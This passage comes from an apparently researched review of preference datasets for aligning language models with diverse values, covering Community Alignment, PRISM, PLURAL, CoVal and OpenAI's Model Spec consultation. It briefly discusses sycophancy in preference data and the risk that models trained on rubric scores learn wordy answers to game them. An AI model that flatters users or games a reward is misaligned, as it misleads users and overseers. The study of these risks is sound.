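| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

Candidate answers from 21 models were only slightly more useful than separate answers from one model, and answers that one model wrote together were clearly better than both. Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuning results for the third set as win rates of "around 70-90%". That fairly describes the results for three of the four kinds of values, but win rates for secular-rational values were weaker, ranging from 55% to 70%, with five of the six below 70%.

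The original models already leaned secular-rational, so they may have had little room to move further in that direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also leaned toward self-expression and still moved a long way further toward it. It may be easier to add enthusiasm for diversity and autonomy to an answer than to make a secular answer about gardening more secular.

Putting ten examples into the instructions worked less well than fine-tuning. It gave win rates of 77% and 86% for self-expression, but only 43% to 59% for the other values. For the smaller model with survival values, it did worse with answers written together (43%) than with PRISM's original answers (49%). This contradicts the claim that the new candidates improved every result, though it is the only exception among 32 comparisons with PRISM's answers.

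The comparison with PRISM's 21 models is also not quite equal. Those tests used PRISM's own instructions and limited answers to 256 tokens (pieces of words), while the others allowed 4,096. Shorter answers have less room to express values. In several of the GRPO runs, the researchers used a stronger penalty against drifting from the original model when the candidates were written separately, because training otherwise broke the model. Some models ended up replying "no" to almost everything. The DPO results for candidates from one model avoid both problems and show the same pattern. For traditional values, the average win rate was 49% with answers written separately and 81% with answers written together.

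### What the experiment leaves open

GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, supplied the training labels and scored the results. On 120 comparisons, it agreed with the researchers' own labels about 86% of the time for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors matter little because they were testing whether a model could learn the judge's preferences, whatever they were. This is a good defence of their negative result, because if a model can't learn the preferences of a perfectly consistent judge from PRISM's answers, it is unlikely to learn the same preferences from people, who are less consistent.

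The defence is weaker for the positive result. A high win rate means that GPT-4o usually rated the new answers as more traditional, but people with traditional values might not like them better. An adapted model can also win because its answers mention the values, even if its advice barely changes. When the smaller model had ten secular-rational examples in its instructions and was asked whether organic food was healthier than genetically modified food, its answer offered "a critical and nuanced perspective" and described the model as a critical thinker, but the advice was much the same as before.

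Zhang and colleagues call the positive result comparatively weak because they tested only two dimensions of values. Two replies to the grieving user might be equally religious but differ in whether they offer comfort or tell the user to be strong. Their examples suggest that writing answers together also brings out such differences, but the researchers did not measure how often. A convincing test would be to train one model on real choices among answers written separately and another on real choices among answers written together, then ask new participants from different groups which model they prefer.

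### Which subjects the prompts leave out

If every prompt is about holidays, even varied answers can't reveal a disagreement about abortion. In Community Alignment, the overlapping data come from fixed prompts that several people judged, so these prompts determine which disagreements the data can show. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to generate them and told it to avoid politics, physical health, mental or emotional health, hate speech, misinformation, human and civil rights, personal safety, terrorism and child abuse.

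These exclusions remove most of the subjects on which people's values conflict most. They probably also rule out the researchers' main example, "I'm struggling with a loss", because it is about emotional health.

Among the everyday uses that remained, Zhang and colleagues favoured those that had divided people most in the YouGov survey, so the fixed prompts are not a typical sample of everyday requests. They may overstate how much people disagree about ordinary tasks while leaving out the sharpest disputes. The average disagreement across them therefore doesn't describe either kind of request.

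Annotators opened 27,961 of Community Alignment's 90,256 conversations with a prompt they wrote themselves, and the other 62,295 with a fixed prompt. For the prompts they wrote, the instructions suggested work, religion, family, relationships, politics and culture as subjects. These prompts also reflect the annotators' real concerns. In the YouGov survey, by contrast, everyone judged answers to other people's questions, and Zhang and colleagues note that participants might have used different criteria for their own.

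However, as in PRISM, usually only one person judges each of these conversations. Researchers can therefore use Community Alignment to compare people's judgments on mild subjects, but usually not on contentious ones.

Developers could close this gap by reusing the annotators' own messages. They could select 300 about religion, politics and family, remove personal details, write four varied answers to each, and have 100 people judge every set. That would take 30,000 comparisons, about 13% of the number in Community Alignment. Developers would still need to choose the messages carefully, because some annotators wrote more than others, and people who volunteer a political opinion may hold stronger views than those who don't.

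### Do annotators simply prefer agreement?

Annotators might also choose an answer more because it tells them they are right than because it reflects their values. A model trained on those choices may learn sycophancy instead of the population's values. Sycophantic models agree with users inappropriately, for example by endorsing a false claim.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this tendency in Community Alignment, HH and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement. The table compares the preferred answers with the rejected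 ones.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Community Alignment's annotators barely favoured answers that agreed with the user, partly because 70% of the answer pairs were tied on agreement. Llama wrote all the answers and was instructed to vary their values, which doesn't necessarily vary how much they agree with the user. The annotators also showed a weaker preference for agreement even when the answers did differ. They chose the more agreeable answer only about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in both HH and Chatbot Arena. If they had favoured agreement as much as annotators in those two datasets, Community Alignment's gap would have been about 5 points.

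Agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated valid claims from invalid ones. When users made false claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Community Alignment's gap was −7.7 for users' unsupported claims about themselves and 4.1 for valid factual claims, which suggests that its annotators favoured agreement a little more when the user was right.

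Less reassuringly, Community Alignment's American annotators favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was false. This result comes from only 375 comparisons and may be partly due to chance.

The overall result held in further checks. The gap was 0.7 points in the part of Community Alignment assigned to English. When two other models were used as graders, the full dataset's gap was 1.5 points with one and 3.4 with the other, still well below the other datasets' gaps. But the graders often gave different labels to the same pair, so the averages are more reliable than any single label.

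Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a more representative group of annotators and more diverse answers may reduce the preference for agreement. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. Another possible reason is that most of Community Alignment's conversations began with a message the annotator hadn't written, and people may like praise for their own ideas more than praise for someone else's. Comparing these conversations with those the annotators began themselves would test this. The researchers work at Meta, and three of them helped to create Community Alignment, so a check by an independent team would be useful. They examined only the recorded choices and trained no models on them, so it is uncertain whether a model trained on Community Alignment would flatter its users less.

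## What do more languages and countries add?

Community Alignment's Indian annotators worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. An annotator from Chennai whose first language is Tamil would probably have worked in English. The dataset would then link an English text to an annotator in India, and neither the language nor the country would reveal much about the culture she grew up in.

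The language of a text, the annotator's country and the annotator's culture are separate, although researchers often use one as a stand-in for another. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that language is a poor guide to culture because English speakers don't share a single set of values and people in the Nordic countries express one culture in several languages. Adding a language to a preference dataset lets more people take part, and adding a country brings in another population to sample. Whether either adds new values depends on who takes part and what they judge.

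### Speaking a language and sharing its speakers' values

If models picked up a population's values while learning its language, developers could skip much of the work of recruiting its members. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They took 35 topics, such as abortion, divorce and whether men make better political leaders, from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They asked each model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten citizens about a topic and to summarise the answers. The prompt named no country, so its language was the only clue to where the citizens lived.

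GPT-3.5 labelled each imagined answer as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the real share in the survey. Their alignment score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's imagined citizens rank the topics by popularity exactly as the real public does, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

The six models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three generations of OpenAI's models. In all four languages, the Gemma models with better benchmark results in a language also came closer to its speakers' values. OpenAI's models showed no such pattern. In the table, a positive coefficient means that better benchmark results were associated with a closer match.

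| Language | Coefficient for OpenAI's models | Models closer to American than to local opinion |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 6 of 6 |
| Portuguese | 0.09 (not significant) | 0 of 6 |
| Danish | 0.01 (not significant) | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 5 of 6 |

Each family has only three models, so one unusual model could change a coefficient's sign. The Dutch result is therefore weak evidence that language skills do harm, but the results show that developers can't rely on language skills to help.

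The best alignment score was only about 0.4. Public opinion in most of the countries correlated with opinion in the others at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that copied American opinion would probably have matched the Danes better than any of these models did. American bias therefore can't be the main problem. The models also gave unstable answers when the researchers reworded a question, and stability predicted alignment better than language skills did. The link between stability and alignment is partly unavoidable, because answers that vary at random can't match any country's opinions.

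Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for Indian languages with six general ones. For one test, they chose 94 opinion-poll questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Among Indians, 53% called military rule a good way to govern, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M, one of the Indian models, gave a 98% probability to "very bad", the answer chosen by 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans.

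None of the Indian models leaned significantly toward Indian opinion when asked in English. Asking in Hindi shifted their answers by an average of only 0.06 on a scale from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a developer who wants a model to reflect Indian values still needs evidence of what Indians value, which fluency in Hindi doesn't provide.

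### Who the English requirement leaves out

Community Alignment is far more multilingual than earlier datasets of personal preferences. French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi account for 66% of its comparisons, whereas only 1% of PRISM's are in a language other than English. Earlier open multilingual datasets of human preferences include OpenAssistant, which is mostly in English and Spanish, and Wang and colleagues' 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages, 30% of them in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues overlook the second, saying that OpenAssistant is the only other such dataset they know of. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) covers even more languages, with 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties.

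Those two datasets, however, record judgments of quality rather than values. Wang and colleagues' annotators judged helpfulness and marked down answers in the wrong language, while Whitehouse and colleagues' annotators judged whether an answer read as if a native speaker had written it. On such a test, even a devout annotator should rate a fluent secular reply above a clumsy religious one. Community Alignment is unusual in asking people for their own opinions in several languages.

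Yet all its annotators had to know basic English, even those who judged only Hindi or Portuguese answers. The data-labelling company screened applicants for this because the instructions were in English and annotators had to write their explanations in English so that the company could check them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent places where nobody speaks English.

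In India and Brazil, this probably tilts the sample toward the middle and upper classes. Most adults in both countries speak little or no English, and those who speak it well have often attended private schools or paid for lessons. About 74% of the Indian balanced subset and 73% of the Brazilian one had completed post-secondary education. The American figure is 76.5%, so the three groups of annotators have similar levels of education, although the three populations have very different ones.

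Requiring English could distort the data substantially. If 15% of a country's adults know enough English to take part, and 40% of them prefer the religious reply to the grieving user, compared with 70% of everyone else, the dataset will show 40%. The true figure for the country is about 66%. Weighting by education would correct only part of the error, because annotators with little schooling who know English may have more in common with graduates than with their neighbours.

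The requirement could also make countries look more alike than they are, because it selects similar people everywhere. That may not matter much for everyday prompts, since people in the YouGov survey could answer in their own language and their preferences were still similar across the five countries. It could matter more for prompts about religion, family and politics, which were mostly left out of that survey.

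Removing the requirement would be fairly cheap. Zhang and colleagues had already paid professionals to translate the prompts, and translating a page of instructions too would have cost little more. Annotators could write explanations in their own language, and auditors could read machine translations of them.

### Translated prompts and local ones

Professional translation lets researchers put the same question to people in every country. If Italians and Brazilians choose differently after reading the same request and answers, the difference can't come from differences in what they asked about. But Community Alignment's fixed prompts started in English, and a set like this will include a request for help with an arranged marriage only if someone writing in English thinks of it.

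Some prompts also make little sense outside the United States. Zhang and colleagues dropped a few of these from the YouGov survey, such as one about getting a good score on the SAT, the American college admissions test. This was sensible, but it removed American concerns without adding any Indian or Brazilian ones. The remaining prompts cover what the countries have in common, which may be another reason why the countries look alike.

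Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *IndoPref* that most multilingual datasets are translated from English and so often sound culturally and linguistically false. They had people write an Indonesian dataset from scratch. Translating into English can also lose information. *CulturALL* (2026) reports a test in 14 languages, in which models answered questions that people had written in their own language and English translations of the same questions. Accuracy was 36.4% on the translations, 8.08% lower than on the originals, even though models usually work best in English. The researchers suggest that translation weakens the cultural context in the original wording. Their test measured correct answers, so it doesn't show whether translation would change which answer people prefer.

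Prompts that annotators write themselves show what people in a country want to ask, but they make countries harder to compare. Suppose 30% of Brazilians' prompts and 10% of Italians' prompts are about religion. In both countries, people choose a religious reply 60% of the time when the prompt is about religion and 10% of the time otherwise. Religious replies will win 25% of the Brazilian comparisons and 15% of the Italian ones, even though Brazilians and Italians would choose them at the same rate if they saw the same prompts.

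Community Alignment contains both kinds of prompt, but only the translated ones have substantial overlap. A better design would collect prompts in each country first, then translate them into the other countries' languages. Italians would judge some questions that Indians had written in Hindi, and vice versa. With 60 prompts from each of the five countries, developers would have 300 shared prompts, and no single country would have chosen all the topics.

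### When a model answers in Hindi

Even when a prompt is perfectly translated, models' candidate answers can differ across languages. Zhang and colleagues found that models' English answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. This lean mostly held in French, Italian and Portuguese, but in Hindi some of the models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

The researchers' example is a request for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. The small model Llama 3.1 8B praised Wikipedia in English for supporting civic engagement and for being accessible and inclusive, but in Hindi it wrote that Wikipedia is free, neutral and accurate and saves time. This could reflect the values in the model's Hindi training data, but the Hindi answer is also written more plainly, with a numbered list and repeated points. A model with weaker Hindi may leave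 out the flourishes about inclusivity that make its English answers look self-expressive. Errors by GPT-4o, which judged the answers, are a less likely explanation, because it was about as accurate in Hindi as in English on the researchers' labelled examples.

If developers generate answers separately in each language, Indians and Americans may receive the same prompt but choose between answers that express different values. A difference in their choices could then come from the model rather than from their own values. To avoid this, developers can translate the answers along with the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did for the YouGov survey.

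Zhang and colleagues suggest using the difference between languages to get a wider range of values, by having a model answer in one language and translating the answer into another. They leave this idea for later work.

Developers could separate the effects of language and country by randomly assigning bilingual people to work in one of their two languages. Community Alignment's Indian annotators worked in their stronger language, so those who used English probably differ from those who used Hindi in region, schooling and income. Since all of them knew some English, many could have taken part in such an experiment.

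### Building comparisons from a survey

Recruiting annotators in dozens of countries is expensive, but social scientists have already interviewed people there about their values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn such interviews into preference comparisons. They started with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European one and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The interviews were usually face to face, and the national samples typically include at least 1,200 people.

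The researchers sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They excluded questions about perceptions, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal beliefs and practices, such as how often someone attends religious services. This is a reasonable way to isolate values, but religious practice may be the best predictor of whether a grieving person wants a reply that mentions faith.

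They then selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the sample to the population on combinations of sex, age and education. They included education because adding it to sex and age explained substantially more of the variation in people's values. This is a clear advantage over Community Alignment, which isn't balanced on education.

PLURAL used a model to write five requests for advice for each person and group of questions, based on the person's demographic details and survey answers. The model also wrote two replies to each request, one that fitted the survey answers and one that went against them. A second step expanded the replies to the length of a typical chatbot answer. All the text is in English, so PLURAL adds countries but not languages.

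The researchers report about 500,000 comparisons, but their description implies 410,000, from 2,000 people with five comparisons for each of 41 groups. The number of people matters more than the number of comparisons, because each country's roughly 20,500 comparisons all come from the survey answers of 100 people. The standard error on an evenly split question is therefore still 5 percentage points. Using the whole survey would reduce this to about 1.4 points in a country with 1,200 respondents.

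### How well does PLURAL reflect its respondents?

The researchers read 50 of the comparisons and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. Some comparisons contained errors, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The researchers also tested whether a simple statistical model could predict which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the synthetic replies, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

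Much of the difference between countries therefore seems to remain after the conversion. But the writing models also saw demographic details and often set their scenarios in the person's country, so some of the 78% may reflect the models' own ideas about Indians or Japanese people. In a further experiment, the researchers had models write similar data for India from invented Indian characters, without survey answers, and trained the same small Llama model on 5,000 comparisons from either this data or PLURAL. Its distance from India's cultural profile fell by 7.0% with the invented characters and by 18.1% with PLURAL, so the survey answers add something beyond the models' own ideas.

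That profile comes from GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine dimensions, such as competitiveness and respect for hierarchy. Training on all of a country's PLURAL data reduced the model's average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). For India, the error fell from 1.30 to 0.94 points on a seven-point scale.

This is still a large error. The real profiles of the five test countries differ from one another by only 0.49 points on average, so another country's profile would probably have described India better than the model trained on Indian data did. Some of the error may come from a difference in measurement, since GPT-5 Mini scored the model's written answers while the managers filled in questionnaires. The five trained models also resembled one another, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the real countries. Models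 fine-tuned on the preferred replies alone, without DPO, kept up to 30%, so the training method causes some of this loss.

The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers from different models. The estimated chance of choosing the PLURAL model's answer over the untrained model's was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The estimated chance of choosing it over the answer from a model trained on Community Alignment was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil. The test used the 36 prompts on which the models' scores differed most, so the gap on ordinary requests is probably smaller. Most of the Indian and Brazilian participants were men under 40.

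These percentages describe which answer participants considered more typical of their country. The researchers also asked which answer fitted the participants' own values, but didn't report those results because they considered the sample too small to represent a population. A participant's answers to the two questions can differ, as with one Japanese participant who wrote that society there emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

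### A broader sample of indirect evidence

PLURAL includes people whom paid annotation platforms would rarely reach, such as older people with little schooling and no English. But none of its respondents saw the replies the dataset records them as preferring. In one comparison, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it and recommends reporting the danger to the authorities. The respondent had presumably told an interviewer that they would never join an unofficial strike, but they might well have made an exception for a dangerous factory.

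Even when a model interprets a survey answer correctly, the answer may not predict what the respondent wants from a chatbot. PLURAL's scenarios are meant to bring values into conflict, so they may exaggerate how much national differences matter in everyday requests, where the YouGov survey found few. Community Alignment arguably has the opposite weakness, because many of its choices concern tone or usefulness and reveal little about values.

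A direct test would be to ask a few hundred people the survey questions, generate comparisons from their answers, and have the same people choose between the replies without knowing which one the model predicted they would prefer. If they usually chose the predicted reply, developers could use surveys to cover countries where they have no annotators. If they chose it only slightly more than half the time, PLURAL's broader sample would help little, because its labels would mostly record a model's unreliable predictions.

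## What do written explanations add to a choice?

Even when people choose a reply themselves, the choice leaves out their reasons. Suppose two annotators both pick the secular reply to the grieving user. One is an atheist who finds religious comfort empty, and the other is devout and thinks a machine shouldn't talk about God. The dataset records the same preference twice, but the devout annotator might welcome a reply that suggests talking to a priest, and the atheist would not.

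A written explanation could distinguish between different reasons for the same choice. The annotator could also mention something that none of the candidate answers offered. But the extra detail is useful only if people describe their preferences accurately and developers can use what they write.

### Comments on a conversation and reasons for a choice

PRISM's comments average 29 words, and each covers a whole conversation. One annotator complained that "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth", which a ranking of the replies could not have expressed. But because the comment is about the whole conversation, a developer can't tell from it which reply should have asked a question.

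Community Alignment asked annotators to explain individual choices. One annotator preferred an answer about children for its "measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". A developer can check whether the chosen answer has these qualities and the other three lack them. The dataset has explanations for 44% of its comparisons, or about 103,000.

It is unclear which comparisons came with explanations. Zhang and colleagues required an explanation at every turn during training, but for only 28% of choices during the main task. The overall figure of 44% would make sense if training conversations supplied about 22% of the comparisons, or if annotators often gave explanations that weren't required. The difference matters when analysing the explanations, because people may choose differently while they are still learning the task, and those who volunteer a reason may have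 stronger feelings than those who don't.

### How Community Alignment checked its explanations

Zhang and colleagues trained auditors at Meta and managers at the data-labelling company to grade explanations as high, medium or low quality. During the training phase, the auditors read explanations from a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. A group of 500 annotators could start the main task only if at least 85% of its explanations were medium or high quality.

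Similar audits continued during the main task. Zhang and colleagues removed annotators who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, and two could be enough for removal. They also removed people who copied and pasted their explanations or whom they suspected of using AI to write them.

These checks are good at catching people who make no effort, but less good at showing whether an explanation is true. Someone who picked an answer at random could look for a strength in it afterwards and write a detailed, convincing reason. The attention tests would catch some of these people, but the audits probably wouldn't.

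Removing people on suspicion of AI use is also risky. More than 80% of the annotators lived outside the United States, and all of them had to write in English. Someone who learned English at school may write more formally than a native speaker, and someone who drafts a reason in Hindi and translates it with software may sound like a chatbot even when the opinion is sincere. Zhang and colleagues give no error rate for their judgments about AI use. Each mistaken removal also takes that person's choices out of the dataset.

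### The same word with different meanings

Explanations also need interpreting. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* examined the instructions, averaging 40 words, that PRISM's 1,500 annotators wrote for an imagined AI model. These instructions express general wishes and don't explain particular choices, but they show that people can mean different things by the same word.

Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the instructions. The next most common, a mixture of helpfulness and friendliness, appeared in 23%. Most people who wanted truthfulness just used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more meant different things by it. Some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds. Others wanted expert consensus, with sources, or peer-reviewed findings. A few wanted knowledge that was unpopular or that "political correctness" might suppress.

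These people might all choose the same answer to a question about the boiling point of water but disagree about vaccines. An answer that cites the expert consensus would satisfy someone who trusts experts but could look like censorship to someone who wants to hear unpopular views. In one PRISM conversation, a user dismissed accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

On other subjects, people asked for opposite things. About 15% of annotators mentioned whether the AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and the rest had mixed feelings. Some attached conditions, for example that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Annotators can't express a condition like that by choosing between two replies, because it concerns what the model should do in a different situation.

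Turning such text into percentages takes judgment. When two researchers independently sorted a tenth of the instructions into the same list of values, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.49. A language model agreed with a human coder slightly better, at 0.55. The two researchers had stable but different ideas of what counted as, for example, a request for customisation. The percentages also reflect what came to mind in a short survey, so the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

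### CoVal: asking people to rate criteria

CoVal reduces the need for interpretation by having people rate specific criteria. Hitzig and colleagues recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 synthetic prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each prompt, participants first ranked four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. The sign of the rating showed whether an answer should meet the criterion or avoid meeting it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

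A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to one prompt. Two criteria for the basic income prompt were that the answer should present arguments for and against, and that it should not hint that poorer people are lazy. A rubric lets a developer see how many people share a reason without deciding whether ten differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

Language models then removed entries that ignored the instructions (such as "+1"), made no sense, had little to do with the prompt or contradicted themselves, as when someone asked for an answer to be neutral and also take a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. OpenAI released them in two versions.

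CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including those that conflict. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up a contribution from each criterion that the answer meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

They then divide the total by the highest score that any answer could achieve.

Participants did not see one another's criteria, so each written criterion has only its author's rating. If everyone who judged a prompt saw the same six ready-made criteria, about nine of the 15 in a typical rubric have a single rating. The formula gives people who write criteria far more influence than people who only rate them. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as one that a single author rates at 10.

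The formula also averages out disagreement. If eight people rate "mention faith" at 8 and eight rate it at −8, the criterion contributes nothing to the score. The data still contain both sets of ratings, but anyone who looks only at the score will miss the disagreement.

CoVal-core has four criteria for about 95% of prompts and fewer for the rest. To make it, a language model rewrote every criterion as something an answer should do and merged those that meant the same thing. It then selected the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with each other, and people reviewed the results. An answer's score is the share of these criteria it meets.

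Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the participants' dominant views. Suppose 70 people rate "leave religion out" at 6 for the grieving user, and 30 rate it at −8. The average is 1.8, so the criterion could be among the final four. If it is, "mention faith" is excluded because the two conflict. The 30 people then have no effect on the rubric, although they felt more strongly than the majority.

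In one published example, a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes a request to explain the Islamic context and another to leave out religious or moral commentary. The core version asks for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. It no longer mentions religion, although most people in Senegal are Muslim.

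### Do the criteria predict what people choose?

To test the scores on new answers, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. For each of 140 of the prompts, participants ranked the answer that had done best in the original study and two rewritten versions of it. A language model had written one version to satisfy more of the criteria and the other, without seeing the criteria, to be more helpful and clear in general.

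When CoVal's scores for two answers differed, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This was true of both versions of CoVal, and of both new and returning participants. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt. CoVal-full put 75% of the pairs of answers in the same order as the average ranking, and CoVal-core 76%.

The second pair of figures is higher because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. For example, 100 people might judge each of four pairs of answers and split 70–30 on every pair. If the scores favour the majority's choice in three pairs and the minority's in the fourth, they match the majority on 75% of the pairs. But they match only 70 + 70 + 70 + 30 = 240 of the 400 individual choices, or 60%. Even scores that always matched the majority would match only 70% of the individual choices.

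This example is close to the reported results, so the participants may have split about 70–30 on a typical pair. Two randomly chosen people would then agree 58% of the time, so CoVal's scores predicted a person's choice about as well as another participant's choice would have. That is a reasonable result for contested subjects, but a developer who reports only the 75% could give the impression that the rubric satisfies three-quarters of people.

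The scores did worse on the original answers, where CoVal-full matched 61% of the crowd's pairwise orderings and CoVal-core matched 58%. This is surprising, because the people who supplied the criteria had just read those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two results are hard to compare, since the original answers had a wider range of scores. But a wider range should have made prediction easier, because they found that people chose the higher-scoring answer more reliably when the gap in scores was large.

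The design of the second study may explain more of the difference. Two of its three answers were improved versions of the third, so scores that only rewarded the improvements would have got many of the comparisons right. The crowd's order may also have been more reliable, because up to 140 people could have judged each prompt, compared with about 17 in the original study. A stricter test would use answers that came from several models and had not been rewritten with the criteria in mind.

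The two versions of CoVal ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so four criteria seem enough to predict the average ranking of these answers. The other criteria weren't necessarily redundant, because leaving a minority's wishes out of a rubric can have little effect on how well it predicts the average.

A rubric also lets people see why one answer scored higher. In one example, a parent asked for help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". GPT-5-Chat met two of the four core criteria. GPT-5-Thinking met all four because it also encouraged the parent to express unconditional love and supplied a script with several ways to start the conversation. Someone who thinks one of these criteria is inappropriate can delete it and recalculate the scores, which is impossible with a reward model's single number.

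The same example also shows a weakness. GPT-5-Thinking's answer was much longer, and a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximise the score could learn to write wordy answers just to meet the criteria. They recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosis and research.

### From explanations to OpenAI's Model Spec

Before OpenAI released CoVal, it used the same study to revise its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) explains the process. Participants ranked the answers, rated criteria and explained their rankings. They had to be able to read English but could write in their native languages.

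OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is an imperfect measure of public support for the Model Spec. The document is open to interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the text. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training. The prompts also covered only some of the document's principles, and participants never read the document.

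Where participants and the model disagreed, OpenAI tried two ways of turning explanations into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported each change, opposed it or had no bearing on it.

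The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to detect an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But one person can't read the explanations of a million people, so OpenAI expects to need automation as it consults more of the public.

Explanations were useful here because a ranking alone can't show what is wrong with a rule. People who dislike an answer that follows the Model Spec may object to the principle or only to how the model applied it. OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where participants' wishes already fitted the principle but its wording was too open to interpretation.

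OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policies, practical limits and risks that participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence but had no authority over the outcome. OpenAI also didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, which would have been the most direct way to check its interpretation of their explanations.

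### Do explanations make better reward models?

Developers can also train on explanations directly. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just et al., 2024) added explanations to existing preference data and adapted methods such as DPO to learn from them. It reported that models learned from fewer examples and became less wordy and less prone to making things up. But a language model wrote the explanations, so the experiment didn't test whether people's own reasons help.

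Two experiments from 2026 used human explanations from HelpSteer3 to train generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then name the better one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that when a reward model is trained on choices alone, with only two answers to choose from, it can pick the right one for a bad reason and still receive the full reward. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as HelpSteer3's annotators, its critique missed their main points 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised model.

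To address this, the researchers gave the model 0 for choosing the wrong answer and 1 for the right one, plus a bonus if its critique shared enough of its main points with the human one. Another model, GPT-5 mini, measured the overlap. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 86% of the time when it could compare the critique with the human explanation, but only 49% of the time without it. The test was small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that human explanations make a model's reasoning much easier to check.

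Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turned the explanations into checklists. They had 60,000 pairs of answers with recorded choices, of which 12,000 also had human explanations. From these explanations, a model learned to list the points that a sound critique of any two answers should cover. A second model then marked each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong:

critique score = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × wrong)

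A critique that covers three points correctly, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. This score added to the reward only if the model chose the right answer, as in the other experiment. Li and colleagues also used the checklist to help the model revise its critique when every attempt had led to the wrong choice.

The table gives average accuracy across seven benchmarks, which test how often a reward model prefers the better answer. The two teams used partly different benchmarks and different training data, so figures are comparable only within a row.

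| Method and base model | Trained on choices alone | Trained with human explanations as well |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 61.6% | 63.4% |
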